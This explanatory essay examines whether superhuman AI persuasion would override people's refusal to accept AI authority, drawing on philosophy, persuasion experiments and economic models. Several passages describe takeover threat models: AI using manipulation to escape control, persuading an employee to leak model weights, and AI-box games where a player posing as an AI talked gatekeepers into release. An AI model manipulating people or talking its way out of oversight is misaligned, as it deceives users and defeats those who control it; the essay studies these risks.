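# Would superhuman persuasion make human skepticism of AI authority irrelevant?

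## Authority, persuasion and what the question asks

AI persuasion is the use of conversational AI systems, such as chatbots, to change what people believe, want or do. Many people say they would not take orders from such a system or accept its word as final. Would that attitude protect them from a system more persuasive than any human, or could the system change their beliefs and actions without their accepting its authority?

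Suppose a voter named Joan would never obey a chatbot that told her how to vote. Two weeks before an election, she asks a chatbot about the two candidates, and its replies contain twenty facts, including votes in the legislature, the cost of a housing plan, and two promises that her preferred candidate broke. She checks three of the facts and finds them correct. She thinks about the rest for some days and then votes for the other candidate. If a friend asked her why, she would mention the housing plan and the broken promises, and probably not the chatbot.

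Joan is invented, but researchers already study situations close to hers. Simon's (2026) *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* describes an experiment in the United States, Canada and Poland in which voters' preferences shifted after they talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Twenty facts is also not a large number. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) counted more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when they prompted one model to argue from information in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

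### Authority

Authority is standing that gives others a reason to believe or obey someone because of who is speaking, regardless of what they say. Philosophers usually separate practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis as an example of theoretical authority. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour has practical authority. A driver has a reason to keep to 55 because the legislature chose that number, and she would have the same sort of reason to keep to 50 if it had chosen 50. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. The political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff similarly described obedience as doing what someone tells you "because he tells you to do it."

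In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception," is that people do well to accept an authority when following its directives is a more reliable way to do what they already have reason to do than working it out for themselves.

Raz also held that a directive is not weighed along with a person's other reasons but "should exclude and take the place of some of them" (quoted in McMyler, 2014, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*). Suppose a manager tells an employee to file the invoices before answering the mail. The employee may think the reverse order is more efficient, but efficiency is now for the manager to judge and no longer counts in her decision. If filing the invoices were dangerous or immoral, though, she could still take that into account.

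By Raz's test, the chatbot has no authority over Joan, because its facts did not replace any of her own reasons. She weighed them along with everything else she knew about the candidates.

Hannah Arendt (1961) went further in *Between Past and Future*, arguing that authority and persuasion exclude each other. Authority demands obedience, so people confuse it with force, but in her account someone who has to use force has already lost authority. She also wrote that "where arguments are used, authority is left in abeyance." Persuasion presupposes equality, while authority rests on a hierarchy that those who command and those who obey both accept as right. On this view, a father who debates bedtime with his daughter sets his authority aside while the debate lasts.

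Arendt was describing a particular historical form of authority that she thought had vanished from the modern world, and she declined to define "authority in general." Still, if she is right about how authority and persuasion relate, refusing authority is a strange defense against persuasion, because someone who persuades by argument isn't claiming any authority for the listener to refuse.

The equality in her account is best read as equality of standing, which means that neither side may command the other, but does not require equal skill. A system that has vastly more information than its listener, and no need to pause for thought, can keep entirely to the form of an argument between equals while the listener has little chance of answering it. Her distinction is also less clear in actual conversation, as when Joan checked three facts out of twenty and took the other seventeen on the chatbot's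 word.

### Authority over belief

Whether taking something on a source's word amounts to accepting its authority depends on what authority over belief, or epistemic authority, is. The most developed account is Linda Zagzebski's, which applies the structure of Raz's account of authority over action to belief. Anne Baril sets out two of its conditions in her review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*. First, when I treat someone as an epistemic authority on some matter, the fact that she believes something replaces my other reasons bearing on it rather than adding to them. Second, my reason doesn't depend on the content of her belief. If she had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities in this sense, so her account allows a machine to be an epistemic authority, and a driver who follows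 the GPS against her own sense of direction is already deferring to one.

Other philosophers dispute parts of this. McMyler argues that authority requires an act of telling. If I copy my neighbor's methods because she is good at gardening, I am treating her as an example, not an authority, because she hasn't told me anything. A chatbot's answers at least have the form of telling. McMyler also doubts that Raz's idea of a reason that shuts out other reasons makes sense for beliefs. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues against the replacement condition, claiming that problematic results follow when an agent replaces all her previous reasons with the bare fact of the authority's belief.

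These objections point to a weaker kind of reliance than deference, one I suspect most readers will recognize in themselves. A person can treat what a source tells her as evidence and weigh it with her other evidence, according to how reliable she thinks the source is. Joan did this with the seventeen facts. She relied on the chatbot for them, but she would have thrown out any that clashed with something she knew. This requires some trust but no submission, so a person can sincerely refuse a chatbot all epistemic authority and still absorb a great deal from it, since almost nobody checks most of the premises in an argument about public affairs.

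Political philosophers distinguish justified authority from *de facto* authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to be obeyed. The question about skepticism concerns *de facto* authority, because it is about how people actually treat an AI, not whether they ought to defer to it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force or payment. In the broad sense, it includes manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, without giving them reasons they can inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, likewise treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, the part that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance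 by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Deception is a special case of manipulation, and coercion falls outside persuasion because it works by restricting a person's options.

Simon uses "persuasion" in the narrower sense of giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The choice of terms matters little as long as the reader knows which sense is meant. The broad sense suits this question better, because someone who relies on her skepticism for protection needs it to work against lies as well as good arguments.

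It is harder to tell whether a given conversation involves manipulation or legitimate influence. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish from legitimate influence. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most existing theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential theory of the bypassing kind, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are unaware of and could not easily notice. This definition fits subliminal cues and misdirection, but it fits guilt trips and nagging poorly because their targets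 can hardly miss them.

Joan's conversation is a hard case for all of these theories. Suppose all twenty facts were true, but the company running the chatbot had instructed it to leave out anything unfavorable to the candidate it was promoting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation allows that someone may manipulate with accurate information by choosing what to include. Each fact would withstand Joan's scrutiny on its own. The collection might well fail, but she could find that out only by learning what was missing.

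### Three kinds of skepticism

People who call themselves skeptical of AI may mean different things. Some won't believe or do something merely because a machine says so. Others doubt the system's competence because they have seen chatbots get things wrong or make things up. Still others suspect that the system, or more likely the company or campaign behind it, is trying to influence them for its own ends.

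A person can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. She may think a chatbot extremely accurate but suspect its operator's motives, or believe that its makers mean well but have built something unreliable. She may also doubt neither the chatbot's accuracy nor its makers' intentions and still refuse to defer, because she wants to make up her own mind. Baril distinguishes doubting competence from suspecting intent when she explains that deferring reasonably to another person's testimony requires trust in the speaker's accuracy and, separately, trust in her sincerity.

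If the listener already accepts an argument's premises or can check them, and the conclusion follows, the argument doesn't have to overcome a refusal to defer, because accepting it requires no deference. Strictly speaking, it doesn't have to overcome the other attitudes either, since a valid argument from premises I already hold remains valid even if a fool or a liar presents it.

Few arguments about politics, health or money are like that, though. Usually some of the premises come from the speaker, so doubts about the speaker are relevant. A listener who doubts the chatbot's competence has a reason to discount each claim she hasn't checked. One who suspects its intent also has a reason to ask what it left out, which she couldn't learn by checking the stated facts one by one. Joan's refusal to defer was sincere, but it made no difference. If she had suspected that somebody was paying for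 the conversation, she might have looked for the other side's twenty facts.

The definitions support no claim stronger than "might have." Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the mental checks people apply to what others tell them, and how well those checks work against a skilled persuader is an empirical question.

### What counts as superhuman

The term "superhuman persuasion" invites pictures of hypnosis. A more useful definition comes from a writer at the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, who proposes some admittedly crude tiers:

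- the median person;
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation;
- the best human beings, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or Bill Clinton in a political discussion face to face;
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaning ability that is meaningfully better than the best human beings on several important dimensions.

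Linch's idea of persuasion includes building relationships, founding movements and changing what people think everybody else believes, as well as winning arguments. It excludes pointing a gun at someone or simply paying them. A later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), adds that the top tier does not require impossibly good arguing or "cognitive exploits," inputs that hijack a mind as malicious code hijacks a program. An example would be a system that is substantially better at politics than Clinton was.

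The scale is awkward to apply because the best human persuaders are best at different things. A system could surpass every human at written argument and still be a mediocre diplomat, so it helps to specify what a supposedly superhuman persuader is superhuman at. Linch's own estimate for mid-2026 systems similarly varies by setting, placing them between expert and best-human level in the laboratory but between the median person and the professional in the world at large.

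Superhuman does not mean irresistible, either. Suppose the best human canvasser alive wins over 10 of every 100 opponents she talks to. A system that wins over 20 would be far beyond any human being, and 80 people would still have turned it down. (In a close election the extra ten could be plenty.)

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with the same basic design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants three questions about how far they agreed with a political position, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the answers to measure each person's attitude. They then randomly assigned each participant to either a text conversation with a persuader or a control conversation with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards,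 everyone answered the same three questions again. The persuasive effect is the difference in percentage points between the two groups' average final attitudes, statistically adjusted for each person's initial attitude.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including how skeptical their members were beforehand. The control conversation accounts for changes unrelated to persuasion, such as people answering a little differently the second time they see a question.

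In an invented example, two hundred people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the center." Half talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge, and the other half talk to a chatbot about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Control conversation | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The first group moved by 12 points, but the gardening group moved by 2 without any persuasion, so the chatbot's persuasive effect is 52 minus 42, or 10 points. Simon compares a shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

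An average like this doesn't show how the shifts were distributed. All hundred people in the persuaded group may have moved by 12 points, or twenty may have moved by 60 while the other eighty stayed where they were. The average also doesn't translate directly into decisions. A ten-point shift takes someone from 45 to 55, and so from opposing the charge to supporting it, but someone who moves from 15 to 25 is still firmly against it.

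Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that already favored one option. Their figures therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and readers cannot compare them directly with figures from a study with a neutral control. They call their measure of changed beliefs and behavior "persuasive efficacy" because both manipulative and non-manipulative parts of a conversation may contribute to it, so the measure does not distinguish changes produced by deceit from changes produced by good reasons.

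Finally, these experiments measure effects only on people who agreed to take part, so the average excludes anyone who would never open the chat. Predicting the effect on a whole population also requires the engagement rate, which is the share of people who enter a persuasive conversation when they have the choice.

### Two readings of "irrelevant"

Skepticism could be irrelevant in the sense that it makes no difference. Suppose researchers repeat the road-charge experiment, but first give half of the persuaded group a warning that makes them suspicious of whoever runs the chatbot. If the effect is 10 points with or without the warning, that suspicion was irrelevant in this first sense.

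Alternatively, skepticism could weaken a strong persuader's effect without eliminating it. Suppose people move by 10 points without a warning and by 6 points with one. Suspicion has then removed two fifths of the effect, which is real protection, but the remaining shift may still matter, depending on the decision. It would take someone who starts at 46 past the middle of the scale but leave someone who starts at 30 well short of it.

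Teaching people to be suspicious is wasted effort if suspicion makes no difference. If persuasive strength merely outweighs suspicion, the teaching still helps, but how much may depend on how strong the persuader becomes. If a system had an effect of 20 points and suspicion still removed two fifths of it, 12 points would remain, which is more than the weaker system achieved with people who had no warning.

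The answer may differ between kinds of skepticism. Refusing to defer may well make no difference against an argument that doesn't rely on deference, as Arendt's distinction suggests. But suspicion of intent gives a person grounds to discount what she hears and look for what is missing, so it could plausibly reduce the effect of persuasion, in some cases by enough that the persuasion doesn't outweigh the suspicion.

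## The case that persuasion makes refusal to defer beside the point

Refusing to defer to an AI doesn't protect people from arguments that don't rely on its authority. Some people who worry about advanced AI go further and expect a sufficiently persuasive system to change what people believe and do, whatever they think of its authority.

### Who holds this view

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, such an AI could use it to escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it wanted. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest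 of global civilization. But the AI wouldn't need to start with strong social skills, because a system good enough at AI research could build them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. The elephant has a much larger brain, but mice don't obey it.

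In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes tried to specify what dangerous persuasion would look like. In her most demanding case, a person talks to an AI for as long as she likes, knowing beforehand that it may lie to her, show her fake videos and try to manipulate her. The AI is a "highly competent" persuader if there is about an even chance that she comes away trusting it more than her other sources and continues to do so for the next few days. Her two milder cases are a companion with as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people also trust it on questions they can't check.

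She estimated the chance that each would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given an effort of about $100 million. She gave 15% for the highly competent persuader and 30% for each of the others, and called these "very made-up numbers." She also thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing their own goals.

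In Barnes's cases, the AI gains a kind of authority by persuading people. A person may at first refuse to take its word, but that refusal is an attitude like any other, and a conversation might change it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, considered a wider range of "persuasion tools," including some that never talk to their target. These tools test and refine propaganda, select what people read, or prompt a human persuader with what to say next. He expected defenses to improve too and the overall shift to be gradual, but he thought even a modest decline in a society's ability to reason together would be dangerous.

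In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes," but didn't elaborate (Fox News, 2023). Two years later he described one in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). If the whole world talked to a single model that kept learning from those conversations, he said, it might gradually convince people of something without anybody, including the model, intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. If Altman's scenario happened, being suspicious of the model's intent would help people little, because the model wouldn't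 intend to persuade them.

The most recent statement is the December 2026 essay by Linch, which makes a case in five steps:

1. AI persuasion is well within the human range today.
2. It can significantly exceed the best human level, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Many of the likeliest ways for AI to take over, including some of the earliest, depend heavily on superhuman manipulation.
4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs at a critical time or by fixing in place preferences that people would have abandoned on reflection.
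5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

Linch wrote most of this before a series of reports in late 2026 about how quickly AI was speeding up AI research. An added note says that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

### The argument in five premises

Linch's case is about how dangerous superhuman persuasion would be. The narrower claim that refusing AI authority wouldn't help needs premises of its own. None of these writers sets them out in quite this form, but the position seems to rest on the following:

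1. A source can influence people who don't accept its authority.
2. People can judge a reason without relying on the credentials of whoever offers it.
3. An AI system can choose its reasons to suit each listener.
4. A person whom the system has persuaded can carry the conclusion to others under her own standing.
5. Persuasive ability can rise above the human peak.

If all five are true, someone could refuse AI authority all her life and still end up with many of the beliefs a system or its operator was steering her toward.

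Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, that a source can influence people without having authority over them. Advertisements influence people who would never take orders from the advertiser. The dispute is about how much influence remains once people know that the source is an AI or distrust whoever runs it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that attach different labels to the same message.

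*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a salesman is the wrong picture of an AI persuader, because trusting the AI will be in people's interest and they will have difficulty noticing when something it tells them is off. A commenter on the essay replied that this is better described as the problem of building trustworthy advisers to whom people can mostly defer. The commenter seems right. Relying on an AI in this way means treating it as an epistemic authority, so a person who refused to do so would escape the danger but would also have to do without the good advice. The scenario shows that refusing to defer could have a large downside, but not that it would be useless.

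**Reasons without credentials.** The second premise is weaker when the listener, like Joan, takes most of the facts on trust. It also doesn't establish whether people judge reasons *well*. If they can't tell a sound argument from a fluent one, their willingness to consider arguments on the merits helps the persuader. Studies that compare the effects of good and bad arguments provide the relevant evidence.

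Barnes suggests that a persuader who knows which of a person's beliefs support which others can target the ones that matter. The persuader doesn't have to lie to do this, and Linch counts strategically selecting true facts as persuasion.

The evidence so far supports this premise less than one might expect. In the 2026 experiments that Clark summarizes in *Import AI 462*, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that the lead came from the amount of information it supplied. Studies that compare personalized with generic messages are a better test of tailoring.

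**Human intermediaries.** Suppose Joan has a sister who never uses chatbots and wouldn't believe one if she did. Over dinner, Joan tells her about the housing plan and the two broken promises. The sister has known Joan for forty years and trusts her judgment about politics, so she changes her mind too. She doesn't apply her skepticism of AI because, as far as she knows, she is just talking to Joan. Questioning Joan's motives wouldn't help her either, because Joan believes what she is saying.

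On this argument, the general public's skepticism matters less than it first appears. A system that couldn't persuade a minister might persuade her adviser, and she would then hear the conclusion from someone with recognized standing. In Linch's example, each general supports a coup because he thinks all the others do. A system could bring that about just by changing what the generals expect of one another, even if none of them regarded it as an authority.

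People who study the risks of AI also care about intermediaries because an AI could persuade them to act on its behalf. Tadepalli points out that this could happen before the AI was able to act in the world on its own. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen calls influence over a human "a weak link or a critical juncture" in other dangers, such as a model's weights leaving the company's control. In such cases, persuading one employee might be enough, even if everyone else was skeptical.

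A weakness of the argument is that people who adopt the system's conclusion don't acquire its skill in defending it. Joan remembers three of the twenty facts and can't answer her sister's objections as the chatbot could. Barnes notes that ideas currently pass from person to person with rather low fidelity, though she fears that persuasive AI would change this.

The size of the effect therefore depends on how many others each persuaded person persuades in turn. If a chatbot changes the minds of 20 people and each persuades an average of 0.5 others, 10 more will follow at the next step. If the average is 0.05, only one more will. An experiment that follows only the chatbot's users can't measure this average, so the evidence has to come from studies of what happens outside the conversation.

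**Beyond the human peak.** The last premise already has some support in text conversation, where AI systems have outdone expert human persuaders. Barnes also sees a reason to expect further improvement: persuasion is easy to practice, because a developer can pay people to chat with a system and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations, far more than any canvasser could have in a lifetime. She concedes that this training is imperfect, because what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe or act on later.

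The main doubt about superhuman persuasion comes from evolution. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* has grown more skeptical that it will come soon, because persuading others has long helped people reproduce, and human minds may already be highly optimized for it in a way that they aren't for mathematics. Barnes adds that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate.

A weaker form of the position could survive without this premise. Barnes observes that the main limit on persuasion today is the time people have for personal conversation. A system no more persuasive than a good friend could change a great many minds if it were available to hundreds of millions of people every evening.

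### The AI-box games

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played two games against people who believed that no AI could talk them into releasing it from a sealed computer. He played the AI and his opponent played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper would win $10 in the first game, or $20 in the second, by continuing to refuse. Both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

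These games understandably impressed people, because the gatekeepers knew exactly what their opponent wanted and had resolved in advance not to give it to him. If a human can sometimes overcome that kind of resolve, it would be rash to assume that a more capable system never could.

Still, these games prove little, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence." The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anything said in them would have worked outside a game. Releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody and cost the first two gatekeepers no more than $20, whereas a person guarding a real one would have much stronger reasons to refuse. There were also only five games, the opponents were people already interested in the subject, and a human played the AI.

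### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

A result from economics gives the position firmer support. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can gain anything from a perfectly rational listener who knows the persuader's goal.

In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers the two possible mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is more than 50% likely and, by assumption, also at exactly 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the judge can see his choices. The law then requires him to report the full outcome truthfully.

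If he investigates nothing, the judge stays at 30% and acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. He does better with an investigation that errs in only one direction. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction *q* of the innocent ones. Bayes's rule, which tells a rational person how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the judge's belief in guilt after a "guilty" report:

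0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which means that 0.7*q* can be no more than 0.3, and *q* no more than 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many "guilty" reports as she will act on, so he chooses exactly 3/7. Among 1,000 defendants, the reports come out as follows:

| | "Guilty" report | "Innocent" report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Innocent defendants | 300 | 400 | 700 |
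| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The judge convicts 600 people, or 60%, although she knows that only 300 are guilty.

No other investigation would get the prosecutor more convictions. A rational judge can't expect evidence to move her belief in guilt in one direction on average, so her beliefs after seeing the reports must average 30%. With this investigation, she holds a belief of 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages 30%. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, so if she convicted in more than 60% of cases, her average belief would exceed 30%.

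Knowing the prosecutor's motive doesn't help the judge, because she has already taken it into account. When she sees a "guilty" report, the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so acquitting would be no more accurate than convicting. If she ignored the reports and acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 700 innocent defendants. By following the reports, she is right about 300 guilty and 400 innocent defendants, which is also 700. Her accuracy is the same, but convictions rise from none to 600. A researcher who measured only the average change in her belief would find no persuasive effect.

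The judge also doesn't defer to anyone. She gives the prosecutor's opinion no weight and considers only evidence she knows to be truthful. The example is a very clear case of influence without accepted authority.

The result depends on what economists call commitment, which means the prosecutor must choose an investigation the judge can see and report its result truthfully. If he could change an "innocent" report to a "guilty" one, he would always do so. The judge would know this, ignore his reports and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that some real settings come close to meeting this assumption. For instance, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial in advance if they want a major medical journal to consider it.

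A little doubt about the report's honesty doesn't make persuasion less effective. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases where the listener can't tell whether a report is genuine or an interested party chose its contents. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor has a 20% chance of being able to replace the investigation's result with "guilty." He can compensate by choosing a stricter investigation that wrongly flags only 2/7 of innocent defendants, and the judge still convicts 60% of the time.

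But if the chance of replacement rises above 3/7, or about 43%, even a flawless investigation can't lead to a conviction. At 50%, all 300 guilty defendants and 350 of the innocent ones would receive "guilty" reports. A defendant with such a report would be only 46% likely to be guilty, so the judge would acquit everyone.

The prosecutor also has to know his judge, because his best investigation raises her belief in guilt only to the threshold for convicting. If she initially put the probability of guilt at 25% instead of 30%, the same "guilty" report would raise it only to about 44%, and he would lose every case. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the starting probability. Robertson finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how much more the judge dislikes losses than she likes equal gains.

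A cautious prosecutor could design the investigation for a judge who might start at 25%. It could then flag only a third of the innocent defendants, and a judge who in fact started at 30% would convict 53% of the time instead of 60%. Knowing her exact starting point would therefore gain him about seven more convictions per hundred cases. This gives some support to the third premise, since a system that has talked with someone for months may have a good idea of what that person already believes.

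But Joan's chatbot doesn't satisfy the commitment assumption. She sees the twenty facts but not the rule by which the system chose them, and nothing obliges it to report what it left out. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who can't commit never gains more than one who can, but their proof assumes a rational listener who allows for everything the persuader might be hiding. If Joan takes the twenty facts for a fair sample, the chatbot may shift her beliefs further than any prosecutor could shift the judge's.

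## The case that human resistance holds

Joan would assume the chatbot's twenty facts were a fair sample only if she never wondered why it had picked them. Some psychologists think people ask such questions constantly, usually without noticing. On their view, Joan's refusal to take orders from a chatbot is only a small part of what protects her, because she also compares what she hears with what she knows and considers who is speaking and why. Any persuader, however skilled, has to get past those checks.

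### Why communication needs wary listeners

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) bases the argument for this view on a conflict of interest between speakers and listeners. A listener wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and the message most likely to do so may be false. If false messages did enough harm, people would be better off not listening. Yet humans depend on what others tell them for almost everything, so they must be sorting good information from bad well enough to benefit on average.

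The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on that paper and later wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), explained the evolutionary side on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If listening harmed the members of a species, they would evolve to stop, much as animals that live in caves lose their sight. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, which is a reliable sign of fitness because a lame or sick gazelle can't do it. A fetus, by contrast, has no reliable way to show how much food it needs. It and its mother compete over her resources by producing huge quantities of hormones, and she ends up providing about as much as she would have anyway.

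A very persuasive AI can usefully be compared to a fetus, which gains nothing from sending a stronger signal once its mother's body has adjusted. But that adjustment took many generations, and people have had only a few years to get used to chatbots. People can learn faster than they evolve, but only if they notice that something is misleading them.

The argument also concerns averages, and a species can benefit from communication overall even if its best liars gain a lot from deceiving others. A *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are much less gullible than many suppose, but finds Mercier's further claim, that vigilance makes deception relatively rare and unsuccessful, far less persuasive.

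Mercier's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people also evolved to judge food well, yet they now eat Doritos. Mercier replied that the damage is smaller than one might expect, since he roughly estimates that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only 10% or so. He thinks people today err mostly by rejecting things they should accept. For example, vaccine-hesitant people have all heard the correct information somewhere but don't accept it.

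### How people check what they hear

Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance in this sense from distrust by comparing it to walking down a crowded street. People walk without worrying about collisions, but they keep track of everyone's path and pay closer attention when somebody seems absent-minded or aggressive.

Some of the checks concern the source's competence and good will. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. A friend who knows Japanese prints is a good guide to them, but not when she has one to sell. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem well-meaning, and by the age of four children expect a dishonest person to tell them something false.

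Adults are bad at catching liars by watching them, though. Even trained observers find it hard to tell when a three-year-old is lying. People who talk with a chatbot may therefore lose less than expected by having no face to watch.

Other checks concern the content of a statement. To understand it, a person has to draw on some of what she already knows, so she tends to notice contradictions without special effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to either trust Lucy less or give up your belief about Gil's job.

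Mercier says that trust in the speaker or a good argument can get an implausible claim past this check. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then hear another person's guess, they move about a third of the way toward it on average. If the two can talk, the one who knows more tends to have more influence, because she can explain how she knows. Arguments can move people much further. Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert spent years looking for simple logical foundations for mathematics, and in Mercier's somewhat simplified account, they gave up as soon as they read Kurt Gödel's proof that the project was impossible.

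Both positions hold that people will accept an argument from a source they don't defer to. Sperber and colleagues describe argument as a way for a speaker to get past a listener's defenses, by reminding him of things he already believes and showing that he can't consistently keep those beliefs and reject her conclusion. The positions differ on bad arguments. Mercier expects listeners to see through most of them, so he thinks eloquence adds little to a poor case.

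### Tired and distracted listeners

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues in the early 1990s seemed to confirm the common assumption that tired or distracted people are easy to persuade. The researchers told participants they would be learning words in Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star," each followed by the word "true" or "false." Participants who were distracted as the verdict appeared later tended to remember false sentences as true, which suggested that people accept whatever they hear and need some effort to reject it.

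Mercier believes nearly the reverse. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he points out that people have no reason to doubt a sentence about an unknown Hopi word, because learning that it is false would tell them nothing useful. When they know something about the subject, as with "soft soap is edible," their first reaction may well be to reject the claim. Sperber and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment that followed Gilbert's design but used statements whose falsity would tell people something, such as "Patrick is a good father," and found that people no longer accepted them automatically.

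Mercier's explanation is that openness and vigilance evolved together. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, so it hardly needs to judge other foods, but a rat will try almost anything and has to be careful. Chimpanzees are more like the koala when it comes to information from others. They generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. On this account, a person too exhausted to use her more recently evolved abilities falls back on the older habit of ignoring what others tell her, and stops changing her mind.

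Mercier's most striking case is from the Korean War. Captors starved, beat and exhausted American prisoners while making them read communist texts, and 23 of about 4,400, or about half a percent, chose to go to China instead of returning home. Mercier thinks there were probably no real converts. Those who went had collaborated in the camps and feared a court-martial.

However, a prison camp is a poor model for a friendly late-night conversation. Reason also reports Mercier's observation that interrogators do better when they build trust and draw a suspect into discussion, which a chatbot can do without losing patience. Researchers also haven't settled how belief works under mental load. The philosophical paper *Belief* cites evidence that people who accept information while distracted go on to reason from it, and argues that believing is automatic while rejecting takes effort. Mercier's claim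 about tired listeners is plausible, but it needs a direct test with a persuader who argues well.

### Assuming the worst about what a speaker leaves out

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could win over a rational judge because he chose what to investigate. In an earlier result, a suspicious listener does much better against a persuader who already has the evidence and can choose only how much of it to show.

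In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a listener who assumes that a speaker withholds information only if it is very unfavorable, a strategy he calls "extreme skepticism." The speaker's best response is then to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

Suppose used cars are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 or $10,000, with equal numbers of each. Every seller has a mechanic's report stating the true value. He can show it or keep it in his pocket, but he can't forge it. Buyers compete, so they pay whatever they expect a car to be worth. If no seller showed his report, every car would sell for the average, $6,000. The owners of the two best cars would do better by showing theirs, and once they do, silence looks worse:

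| Cars whose sellers stay silent | Price for a silent seller | Sellers who now gain by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| All five values | $6,000 | $8,000 and $10,000 |
| $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| $2,000 and $4,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | None |

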